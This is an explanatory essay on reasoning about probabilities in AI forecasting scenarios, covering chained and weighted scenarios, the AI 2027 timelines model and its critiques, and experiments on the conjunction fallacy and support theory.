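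A conditional claim works in the same way but doesn't need a whole story around it. For example, if AI does most of the research at an American company before 2030, the government has a 50% chance of taking control within two years. Two people can agree on this claim even if one thinks the condition has a 5% chance of being met and the other thinks it has a 60% chance. A grader can't score the claim unless the condition is met, so a writer who makes only conditional claims may never be proved wrong. Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues defend conditional storylines in climate research partly because such storylines guard against false precision. That is a good reason to use them, but a writer who wants to forecast also has to say how likely the condition is.

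### Multiplying along a chain

Many vignettes depend on a chain of events, for example:

1. By the end of 2028, AI does most of the programming at a leading American company.
2. Research there then goes at least three times as fast.
3. A foreign government steals the company's best model.
4. The US government takes control of the company.
5. The company still has the world's most capable AI at the end of 2031.

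If the writer gives each of the five steps an 80% probability, the whole chain has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%. Ten steps at 90% come to about 35%, as with the ten periods without a disruption. Each story will therefore probably fail somewhere, even though every step in it is likely.

This arithmetic is only valid if each figure is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened:

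P(A₁ and A₂ and A₃ …) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂) × …

In a vignette with two steps, suppose the first has a 50% chance. The second has an 80% chance if the first happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%. The chance of both is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. A writer who multiplies the overall figures gets 0.5 × 0.45, or about 23%, which counts the doubt about the first step twice. A realistic example is the theft of an AI model, which may look unlikely in general because most futures contain no model worth stealing, but quite likely once the earlier steps in the vignette have happened.

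Steps often share a cause, and then the overall figures can mislead badly. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is, each of the five steps has a 95% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 45% chance. Each step then has an overall chance of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 80%, as before. But the chance of all five is

0.7 × 0.95⁵ + 0.3 × 0.45⁵ = 0.55

The story's probability has risen from 33% to 55%, although no single step, taken alone, has become more likely. Each success is evidence that research is easy to automate, which makes the next success more likely. A writer who worked through this chain correctly would give the steps 80%, 87%, 91%, 93% and 94%, whose product is also 55%. The writer doesn't need to correct separately for the correlation if they estimate each step's probability assuming the earlier steps have happened.

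*Global-Change Scenarios* also argues, without the arithmetic, that a detailed scenario need not be extremely unlikely if a few deep uncertainties strongly influence everything else in it. It adds that people often have no way to test whether these links are real. Links can also make a scenario less likely. If rapid job losses make strict regulation more likely, a story with the job losses but without the regulation is less likely than the separate figures suggest. If each of five steps has an overall probability of 80%, the chance of all five could be anything from 0 to 80%, depending on how they are connected.

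A chain also gives the probability of only one route to an outcome. Suppose the five steps have a 33% chance of all happening and lead to a treaty between the United States and China, and the treaty would still have a 25% chance if any step failed. The probability of a treaty is then 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.25, or about 50%. Critics who multiply the probabilities of a vignette's steps and get a small number have therefore shown only that this route to its ending is unlikely.

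### Weighting a scenario set

Many routes can lead to the same event, so a forecaster who wants its probability needs to consider several scenarios. The forecaster assigns each scenario a probability, multiplies it by the event's estimated chance within that scenario, and adds up the products.

Suppose the event is that the US government takes control of a leading AI company by the end of 2035. A forecaster defines three scenarios by when AI can first do the whole job of an AI researcher. In the fast scenario this happens by the end of 2029, in the medium one between 2030 and 2036, and in the slow one later or never. All three assume that no war, ban or disaster stops work on the most advanced AI for a year or more before 2036. The residual covers all other futures, including ones where that assumption fails and ones so strange that the definitions no longer make sense.

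| Scenario | Weight | Chance of government control | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.140 |
| Medium | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 |
| Slow | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| Residual | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.3075 |

The event therefore has a probability of about 31%. The fast scenario contributes slightly more than the medium one, although it has less than half the weight. Using only the most likely scenario would give 30%, which is close only by luck. If the fast scenario had a weight of 0.35 and the medium one 0.30, the most likely scenario would give 70%, and the full calculation about 37%.

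The 20% for the residual is the weakest number in the table. The IPCC called uncertainty about what a set of scenarios leaves out "in principle, non-quantifiable", and a forecaster may reasonably refuse to guess the chance of an event in futures nobody has described. Refusing makes little difference here, because the total is 29% if the event never happens in the residual and 39% if it always does. Leaving out the residual is riskier. In Messer's account for Penn State University, a researcher named Keller warned that omitted scenarios may include unlikely events with severe effects, and that omitting them can lead to poor decisions.

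The forecaster can update the weights when new evidence arrives. Suppose that in 2027 independent testers report that an AI system has completed a month-long research project without human help. The forecaster had given such a report, in advance, a 60% chance in the fast scenario, 30% in the medium one, 10% in the slow one and 25% in the residual. To apply Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies each old weight by the chance of the report in that scenario, then divides each product by their total so that the new weights sum to 1.

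| Scenario | Old weight | Chance of the sign | Old weight × chance | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.39 |
| Medium | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | 0.44 |
| Slow | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.08 |
| Residual | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.305 | 1.00 |

(The new weights sum to 0.99 because of rounding.) With these weights, the chance of government control is 0.39 × 0.7 + 0.44 × 0.3 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.2, or about 43%. The medium scenario is still the most likely, so a forecaster who tracked only the top scenario would have seen no change.

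This calculation assumes that the sign and the event are independent within each scenario. Someone who already knew the fast scenario was true, for example, would learn nothing more about government control from the testers' report. The assumption is reasonable for a test of what AI can do, but not for a sign such as officials moving into a company's offices, which bears directly on whether the government will take control. Suppose officials moving in were as likely in each scenario as the test result, but also raised the chance of control within the medium scenario from 30% to 50%. The overall chance of control would then be 52% instead of 43%. When a sign bears directly on the event, the forecaster has to re-estimate the event's chance within each scenario as well as change the scenarios' weights.

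Weights for the years before transformative AI will always be partly guesswork, so it helps to try more than one set. Someone who expected slower progress might use 0.10, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.15, which gives the event a probability of 23% before the sign appears. Someone who expected faster progress might use 0.35, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.10, which gives 39%. If a plan makes sense at both 23% and 39%, decision-makers don't need to settle whose weights are better. Trying several sets keeps most of what the planners wanted from scenarios and still tells readers what the forecaster believes.

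### Mode, median and mean

Forecasts of arrival dates usually have a long tail of late dates. AI of a given ability can't arrive earlier than now, but it might arrive many decades after the most likely date (the mode). This makes the median later than the mode, and the mean (the average of the dates, weighted by probability) later still.

Suppose a forecaster considers only five possible dates for AGI:

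| Year | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 25% |
| 2030 | 20% | 45% |
| 2033 | 20% | 65% |
| 2040 | 20% | 85% |
| 2060 | 15% | 100% |

The mode is 2028, the median is 2033 and the mean is about 2037. Moving the last 15% from 2060 to 2100 raises the mean to about 2043 but doesn't change the mode or median. If that 15% stood for "never", the mean would be undefined, which is one reason forecasters prefer to report medians.

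A vignette set in 2028 would be an honest modal scenario for this forecaster. But readers who took 2028 for the median would think AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by then, twice the forecaster's estimate. They might abandon a five-year project that the forecaster would have advised them to finish. If 2028 passed without AGI, they would probably decide the forecaster had been wrong, despite the 75% chance the forecaster had given that result. The "AI 2027" team's correction about its dates concerned this confusion.

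The mode also depends on how the forecaster groups the dates. The most likely single year in the table is 2028, but the most likely decade is the 2030s, with a probability of 40%. The phrase "the most likely scenario" is therefore incomplete unless the writer says how finely they divided the possibilities.

Writing forwards and choosing the most likely next step each time has a similar problem. Suppose there is a 55% chance that governments leave AI companies alone in 2027 and a 45% chance that they step in. If they leave the companies alone, the most likely sequel has only a 40% chance. If they step in, one sequel has a 90% chance. A writer who always takes the most likely next step will tell a story with a probability of 0.55 × 0.4, or 22%. The story in which governments step in and the 90% sequel follows has a probability of 0.45 × 0.9, or about 41%. Writing forwards still protects a writer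 from forcing the plot towards a chosen ending, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished story is the most likely one. A writer can catch this by sketching the main alternatives for a few periods whenever the options are close in probability, before dropping them.

### Checking the weights

A few checks will catch weights that can't all be right, but they won't make the weights accurate. Psychologists have found that vivid detail can distort people's estimates even when the arithmetic is sound.

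- **The classes exclude one another.** If "fast progress" and "government control" are two of the scenarios, a future with both would count twice. The forecaster should either combine them into four classes or treat one as an event that can happen within the other.
- **The weights add up to 1.** People who judge each scenario separately may well give 40%, 50% and 30%, which makes 120%. Someone who bought bets at those odds would pay $1.20 for tickets of which at most one could pay out $1.
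- **The residual is above zero.** A residual of zero means the forecaster is certain that the future will match one of the written outlines. No evidence can raise a weight of zero later, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old weight.
- **No story is more probable than any of its parts.** If the chain that ends in a treaty has a 33% chance, the treaty can't have a 20% chance.
- **The possible updates average out to the present estimate.** In the worked example, the sign has a 30.5% chance of appearing and would raise the event to about 43%. If it fails to appear, the same method gives about 25%. The average, 0.305 × 0.43 + 0.695 × 0.25, comes back to 31% apart from rounding. A forecaster who would raise the estimate if the sign appeared but not lower it if the sign failed to appear has made a mistake.
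- **At least one branch has an outside estimate.** This should come from something other than the story, such as the record of similar events or a forecast by people who haven't read it.

The outside estimate takes the most work, and it is the only check that compares the weights with anything beyond the forecaster's own opinions. Suppose a vignette has Congress pass a sweeping AI law within a year of a major accident, and the writer gives this 60%. The writer could list major accidents in other industries, such as aviation, chemicals and banking, and count how often a sweeping law followed within a year. If that happened in one case out of ten, the writer needs either a specific reason why AI would be different or a lower probability. Readers can dispute the choice of comparison, but they can also see the list and propose a better one.

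## Where the dates in AI 2027 came from

In "AI 2027", OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March 2027, meaning an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and works far faster. The date is older than the model that the team published alongside the story to show why it considered 2027 plausible. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the date matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, and the team's modelling was part of the reason he later moved his median to 2028. Critics have since criticized the model in detail, and the dispute shows how much support a calculation can add to a vignette's dates.

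### What the April 2025 model calculated

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) defined a superhuman coder as an AI that a company with 200 research engineers could run as 6,000 copies on 5% of its computing power, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI had to carry out experiments but didn't have to choose them. The forecast assumed that no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply problem would get in the way, so it left out most of the disruptions that Harms found missing from the story.

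The first of its two methods extended the trend in AI time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had found that the best public model of early 2025 could do 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Time horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 and every 3.5 months since 2024, though the 3.5-month figure was based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months.

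Lifland and Jurkovic then had to guess what time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland thought that an AI able to do six-month projects in a real company would be enough. He raised this to 10 years on METR's scale, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people it timed were not the best programmers. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's central guess was a month and a half.

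Ten years of work is about 20,000 hours, which is 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes. At 4.5 months each, these take 73 months and end in spring 2031, four years after the date in the story. Two further assumptions brought the date forward:

- **The curve.** Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The 16.3 doublings then take 37 months and end in spring 2028. He gave another 45% to steady doublings and 10% to doublings that slow down.
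- **AI speeding up AI research.** Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and the model phased this speed-up in gradually before the coder arrived.

The coder arrives in January 2027 with both assumptions, some small adjustments and all of Lifland's inputs at their middle values, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It arrives in September 2028 with the research speed-up but steady doublings. The model ran the calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn from the forecasters' ranges, to show how uncertain the answer was. Lifland's median was August 2027, with a 10% chance of a date after 2039.

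The second method, which Lifland trusted more, started from RE-Bench, a METR test made up of AI research tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, then added the time needed to get from success on the test to success in a real company. They broke this into seven gaps, measured in months of progress at the 2024 rate. These were their middle estimates:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
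|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several linked projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Some of these numbers are based on trends, but others are little more than guesses. For the third gap, Lifland multiplied three guessed ranges with the help of a chatbot, got 0.8 to 45 months, and kept that range because it seemed roughly right.

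FutureSearch, whose professional forecasters contributed to the model, expected most of the gaps to be wider. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* gives some of the reasons. Even on a single project, a team of AI agents has to decide which approach to try first, who does which part and how to combine the results. Forecasting inside a model also makes it hard to consider every factor.

FutureSearch's median from this method was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. When the forecasters allowed for things outside the model, such as politics and the economy, their medians became 2033, 2030 and 2028 respectively. This five-year disagreement among people using the same framework is visible in the supplement but not in the story.

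### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. The main target was the faster-than-exponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total time for any number of doublings can never exceed

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

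The time horizon therefore becomes infinite 45 months after March 2025, at the end of 2028. This makes the other inputs matter much less than they seem to. Here is how long it takes to reach the low, middle and high ends of Lifland's range for the required time horizon, before any speed-up from AI research:

| Time horizon needed | Doublings | Steady doublings | Shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
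| 1 month | 9.3 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |

Lifland's very wide uncertainty about the requirement shifts the date by more than five years if every doubling takes the same time, but by only 13 months if each doubling is faster than the last. The starting point also matters little when doublings speed up. If AI in 2025 had been able to do only tasks that take a human 15 nanoseconds, rather than 15 minutes, the curve would reach 10-year tasks only eight months later.

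AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that this misuses the curve. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a 15-nanosecond time horizon would be at a much earlier point on the curve, where doublings are slow. Anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling. This answers the nanosecond example well, but the date of the infinite time horizon still depends on just two numbers, the current doubling time and the rate at which doublings shrink. The date is September 2032 if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, and September 2027 if each is 15% shorter. The original model fixed this rate at 10% in every run that had this curve.

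Lifland later tested the 10% against his own intuition. Without looking at what his answers would imply, he estimated how hard it is to extend AI's time horizon from one hour to four, from one week to four, and from one year to four. His answers implied that each doubling is about 7% shorter than the last between the hours and the weeks, and about 30% shorter between the weeks and the years. He concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short time horizons compared with long ones, but he didn't find a better curve that was as simple.

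The project's reasons for expecting faster-than-exponential growth are stronger than its reasons for choosing this particular curve. If an AI is better than humans at tasks of every length, its time horizon on METR's definition is probably infinite, as METR's researchers had pointed out. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is ever built, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The project also argued that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires planning and noticing mistakes, skills that carry over between long tasks, whereas very short tasks need many separate pieces of knowledge. It now thinks it should have given the faster curve a probability above 45%.

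However, the argument from infinity doesn't give a date for the bend. The project accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before AI overtakes humans at everything, though it thinks an earlier bend is more likely. Past data can't settle this. When titotal fitted two curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable numbers, they matched about equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other gave only a few months. titotal also drew six curves, each with a story about which data points to trust, and got dates for superhuman coders ranging from less than a year away to never. The project said it agreed with that exercise and liked it.

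### The bug, the graph and the unused fit

The critique also led to the discovery of a programming error. The model was supposed to raise the research speed-up gradually from 1.1 in early 2025 to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. A speed-up of 1.1 means that AI adds 10%, and the team had intended to interpolate the added part. Halfway there, the correct value was

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) = 1.87

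but the code interpolated the whole figure and got

1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) = 3.06

In the model, AI was therefore speeding up research far too much years before the superhuman coder arrived. titotal had noticed that something was wrong by running the formula backwards. It gave a speed multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI tools were slowing research down, and the rise since then was much bigger than the 3% to 30% that Jurkovic himself estimated. Correcting the error made Lifland's median about nine months later. It also made the faster curve match past time horizons much better, but the steady one matched them worse. The project said the good match was luck, because it had not tested the model against past data before publishing.

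Another objection was about the graph that most readers saw, whose curve hadn't come from the model. "AI 2027" illustrated its forecast with this curve, which ran through METR's data to a superhuman coder in early 2027, and members of the team later posted new AI results on versions of the graph. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. The first version also showed the latest AI system with a time horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out the two oldest systems, which fitted the curve badly. Lifland agreed that the curve didn't represent the model, and said it had been meant only to give a rough sense of it.

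Because of this mismatch, AI progress later looked well behind schedule when compared with the published curve, but on time when compared with the model. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that time horizons were growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that produces a superhuman coder in March 2027.

titotal also found that the second method made little use of its own starting point. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, which put human-level performance in 2026. For the simulation, however, they entered their own judgements. Lifland's range ran to January 2031 and Jurkovic's ended in November 2026. The fit itself depended on an assumed maximum score well above the best human's. When titotal let the data choose the maximum, the curve levelled off near the scores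 that AI had already reached.

The forecasters had good reason to reject that result, because people had already scored much higher on the test. Forecasters also often adjust a fitted curve using other knowledge. But the write-up made the fit look more important than it was. The forecasters conceded that they had joined the RE-Bench and time-horizon parts badly. In December 2025 they added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The notice would have helped readers more in April, when the forecast was published.

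Peter Johnson, another critic, prompted larger changes. New ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, but the original model assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, progress would stay twice as fast. Correcting this added 13 months to Lifland's median from the first method. Together, the changes that Johnson and titotal prompted and a few of the team's own moved that median from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid each critic $500.

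titotal's broader complaint was that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. The project answered that people can't avoid the question. Someone deciding whether to start law school is betting on when AGI will arrive, even if they refuse to name a year, and the project would rather they combined intuition with a model than used intuition alone. That is reasonable as long as the person treats the model as one input and checks how the decision changes if its date is wrong by five or ten years. Both sides recommend plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, though the project wants those plans to include AGI arriving soon.

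### The model that replaced it

In December 2025 the project released the AI Futures Model, which covers the path from automated programming to superintelligence. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all of a company's programmers. This milestone is easier to reach than the superhuman coder, which must also be about 30 times as fast. The model then estimates how quickly AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing and learning from experiments, and how fast AI improves once it does all the research. It still relies on METR's time horizons and a guess about how long they need to be.

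With Lifland's middle values, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old one did with the faster curve. The project attributes about two of those years to AI helping research less before the superhuman coder arrives. Slower growth in computing power and staff accounts for about one year, and the need for computing power to run experiments for another. Changes to various estimates, mostly about time horizons, account for the last year, part of which reflects slower progress on METR's tests than the old model had predicted. But the project says improvements to the modelling changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

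The new model also gives a lower probability to the second half of the story, in which OpenBrain goes from automated programming to superintelligence within 2027. With Lifland's inputs, the chance of making that transition in under a year is 26%. He raised this to 30% to account for factors outside the model, such as automated chip production.

### How the authors' own dates moved

Readers often confused the story's year, the model's results and the authors' personal views with one another. In April 2025, the model's most likely year was 2026 under Lifland's first method and 2027 under his second, while his personal median was 2030, three years later than the story's year. A comment under *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* points out that the story's first footnote said the story showed "something like our mode", but the footnote gave no one's median.

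| Stated in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028, for AGI | 2030, for a superhuman coder |
| December 2025 | late 2029, for an Automated Coder | mid-2032, for an Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | mid-2028, for an Automated Coder | mid-2030, for an Automated Coder |

The Automated Coder should arrive before either of the April 2025 milestones, so the table understates how much later both men's forecasts became during 2025. In December, Kokotajlo also gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. He still expected roughly the events of "AI 2027", but a year or two later and with no company as far ahead of its rivals as in the scenario.

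The April 2026 figures come from AI Productivity (2026), a website about AI tools, which reports that the project switched to a newer version of METR's time-horizon measurements. It gives Lifland's previous median as early 2032, a few months before the date in his December post. The two men's dates had moved later for most of a year, then moved about a year and a half earlier within a few months.

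None of this shows whether the forecasts are well calibrated, but one case slightly favours judgement over calculation. In April 2025 the second method gave a median of December 2028, and Lifland set his own at 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. The method did turn out to contain mistakes, and he now thinks 2030 was the better answer. He made the same kind of adjustment to the new model, moving its date for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032.

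Publishing the model let outsiders find errors that added more than two years to one of its dates. They could not have found an interpolation error if the date had been a guess. Publishing it also showed which assumptions matter most. In December 2025, Kokotajlo replaced the faster curve in the new model with steady doublings and changed nothing else. His date for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034, a bigger change than any revision to his median since "AI 2027" came out. Steady doublings at the faster rate seen since 2024 gave 2030. He worried that METR might stop measuring time horizons by 2027 because long tests cost so much, which would make it hard to tell which curve AI was following. A writer who dates a vignette with a model like this should print the date each curve gives next to the story.

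## How vivid scenarios change probability judgements

People often judge an event more likely after reading a story about how it could happen, even if the story contains no new evidence. The effect may be stronger for a vignette's writer than for its readers, because the writer spends far longer thinking about the story. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1970s, sometimes with professional forecasters as subjects.

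In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. Everyone chose from nine probability categories, from "less than .01%" to "50% or more".

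The average was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which stop a few very high answers from dominating.) A break in relations that follows an invasion is only one kind of break, so it can't be more likely than a break of any kind. The forecasters nevertheless gave it more than three times the probability. The same researchers found this pattern in two other forecasts:

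| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls 30%: 0.36% |
| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000: 3.1% |

All these probabilities are small, and a rise of a third of a percentage point would rarely change a decision. The experiments don't show how much a story would change the estimate of someone who starts at 20% or 40%, as many people do with questions about AI.

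Tversky and Kahneman thought that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. A break in relations would be fairly likely after an invasion of Poland, and that higher figure pulls up the estimate for the whole story. They tested the causal link with a question about Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Other students got a version in which Mr. F. had the heart attack and an unrelated Mr. G. was over 55. Only 29% of them rated the combination as more likely than the heart attack alone, because one man's age doesn't help explain another man's heart attack.

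Adding a motive can have the same effect as adding a cause. In another problem, students ranked the likely findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a smuggling conviction. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it above the option that he was a drug addict. The share was 50% when the option said he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", although this longer statement rules out every other motive. A good vignette includes motives and causes throughout, so each addition that makes the story easier to believe can also make it less likely to come true.

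### Did the invasion tell forecasters something new?

A more charitable explanation of the Polish result is that the first group lacked imagination and nobody made an error of logic. A forecaster asked only about diplomatic relations might not think of Poland. A forecaster who reads about an invasion might realise that it is a real possibility and would probably cause a break in relations, and can then reasonably give a higher probability.

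The experiment can't rule this out, because no forecaster judged both versions. Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, so the analysts knew of the crisis, but they may not have thought of it when they answered. The oil result gives the objection some support. The effect was smaller there, and Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. If the added cause works partly by reminding people of something, it should have less effect when they are already thinking of it.

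But the objection can't explain the answers about Mr. F. Most students chose the longer statement even though they saw both side by side and everyone knows that older men have more heart attacks. So reminding people of possibilities may explain part of the Polish result, but people also make the mistake when they need no reminder.

A reader can use this distinction to check their own reaction to a vignette. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance that the US government will take control of a leading AI company by 2030. They then read a story in which China steals the company's best model and the government steps in, and they give that sequence 12%. Because the story describes only one way a takeover could happen, they must now give at least 12% to a takeover for any reason. If that seems right, the story has reminded them of something they had neglected, and they should keep the higher figure.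 If it seems too high, they should lower their figure for the story.

### The argument about wording

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made a broader objection in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991). He argued that most supposed errors of this kind don't violate probability theory, because researchers had ignored the difference between the probability of a single event and the frequency of many. The debate has centred on a question about an imaginary woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear protests. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

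Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (1999) that people who answer this way may be interpreting the question sensibly. If "probable" had its mathematical meaning, Linda's biography would be irrelevant, and people normally assume that what they are told is relevant. They may therefore take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Of 18 students in Munich who answered the Linda question, 15 broke the conjunction rule. The researchers then asked them to explain the word "probability" to someone with poor German. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility".

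In another experiment, students in Salzburg first said how typical Linda was of each group, which gave them a different use for the biography. This reduced the share who broke the rule from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who were thinking aloud. When 20 students in Munich estimated how many of 200 women like Linda belonged to each group, none broke the rule.

This is good evidence that many people don't hear the Linda question as a question about probability. It is a weaker objection to the forecasting experiments, in which people chose a percentage for a dated event. Tversky and Kahneman had also run an experiment that avoided both the word "probability" and the word "and". Students bet on which sequence of colours would appear in repeated rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another added a green at the start, which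 made it look more typical of a mostly green die. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, so the shorter one is the better bet. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real stakes chose the longer one.

Hertwig and Kahneman eventually agreed to design experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as the arbiter who collected the data. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, asked separate groups of students how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. Hertwig expected the effect to disappear with clearer wording. The word "and" can mean that someone belongs to either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues", so he proposed "and are" instead. The experiments also varied the number of filler items, which are other descriptions, such as "high school teachers", that each student had to judge. These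 were the average answers:

| Description | One filler | No fillers | Five fillers, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Asking for frequencies didn't by itself remove the effect. Hertwig's wording removed it only when there were no fillers. Kahneman suspected that people reason more carefully when they see a description alone, but when they see several, they compare them by how well each fits the person. A second character, a rebellious artist's son called James, produced no effect with one filler and a clear effect with five. The two sides still disagreed about what the results meant.

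Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test in a preregistered study of 1,032 people. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The conjunction effect appeared in the Linda vignette but not in the James one, and the ambiguity of "and" didn't explain it. The effect is real but depends on the story, so we can't assume that every added detail makes a vignette more convincing.

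Most of this dispute concerns whether people follow the conjunction rule when the question helps them see it. Vignette readers get very little such help because, like the two groups of forecasters, they see only one version, in their case the detailed one. Tversky and Kahneman found that training in statistics helped when people could compare the two statements directly, but that trained and untrained people gave similar answers when they saw only one, so a vignette may mislead even readers who know the rule.

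### Support theory and the physicians

The conjunction experiments compare an outcome with a longer story that contains it. A related problem appears when people judge several outcomes that exclude one another. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained it with support theory, which says that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of description A against its alternative B is

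P(A rather than B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

where *s* is the support. The theory's main assumption is that a description gains support when it lists specific possibilities. "An accident" has less support than "a traffic accident, a drowning, an electrocution or any other accident", although the two cover the same events. The resulting rise in judged probability is the unpacking effect.

Lumping possibilities together can push a total above 100%. Suppose AGI could arrive before 2030, in the 2030s, or later (including never), and each possibility has a support of 2 when named separately. Any two lumped together as "any other time" have a support of 3 instead of 4. A person asked only about the period before 2030 will give it 2 / (2 + 3), or 40%. People asked only about one of the other periods will also say 40%, so the three answers add up to 120%. If the period before 2030 is compared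 only with "any other time", the answers are 40% and 60%, which add up to 100%. The theory therefore predicts that totals will be 100% for two complementary descriptions and higher for three or more.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested both predictions on doctors and medical students. They gave 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University the case of a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack. Each physician judged one of four outcomes, chosen at random:

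| Outcome | Average probability | Rescaled to total 100% |
|---|---|---|
| He dies during this stay | 14% | 9% |
| He leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% | 16% |
| He lives for one to ten years | 55% | 34% |
| He lives for more than ten years | 69% | 42% |
| Total | 164% | 100% |

(The rescaled figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the average answers should have totalled about 100%. The total is imprecise because there were so few physicians, but its 95% confidence interval, from 134% to 194%, is well above 100%.

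The physicians had little reason to take the question itself as a hint that the outcome was fairly likely, because they knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes for the same patient. The researchers also gave the case to 149 medical students. Half estimated the chance that the patient would survive his stay, and half estimated the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which total 99%. If people simply overestimated whatever they were asked about, this total should also have exceeded 100%.

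Unpacking can also change what people do. The same researchers described a woman with a fever, a headache and a long-standing immune disease to 148 students. When the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious possibilities, 32% did, although the symptoms were the same.

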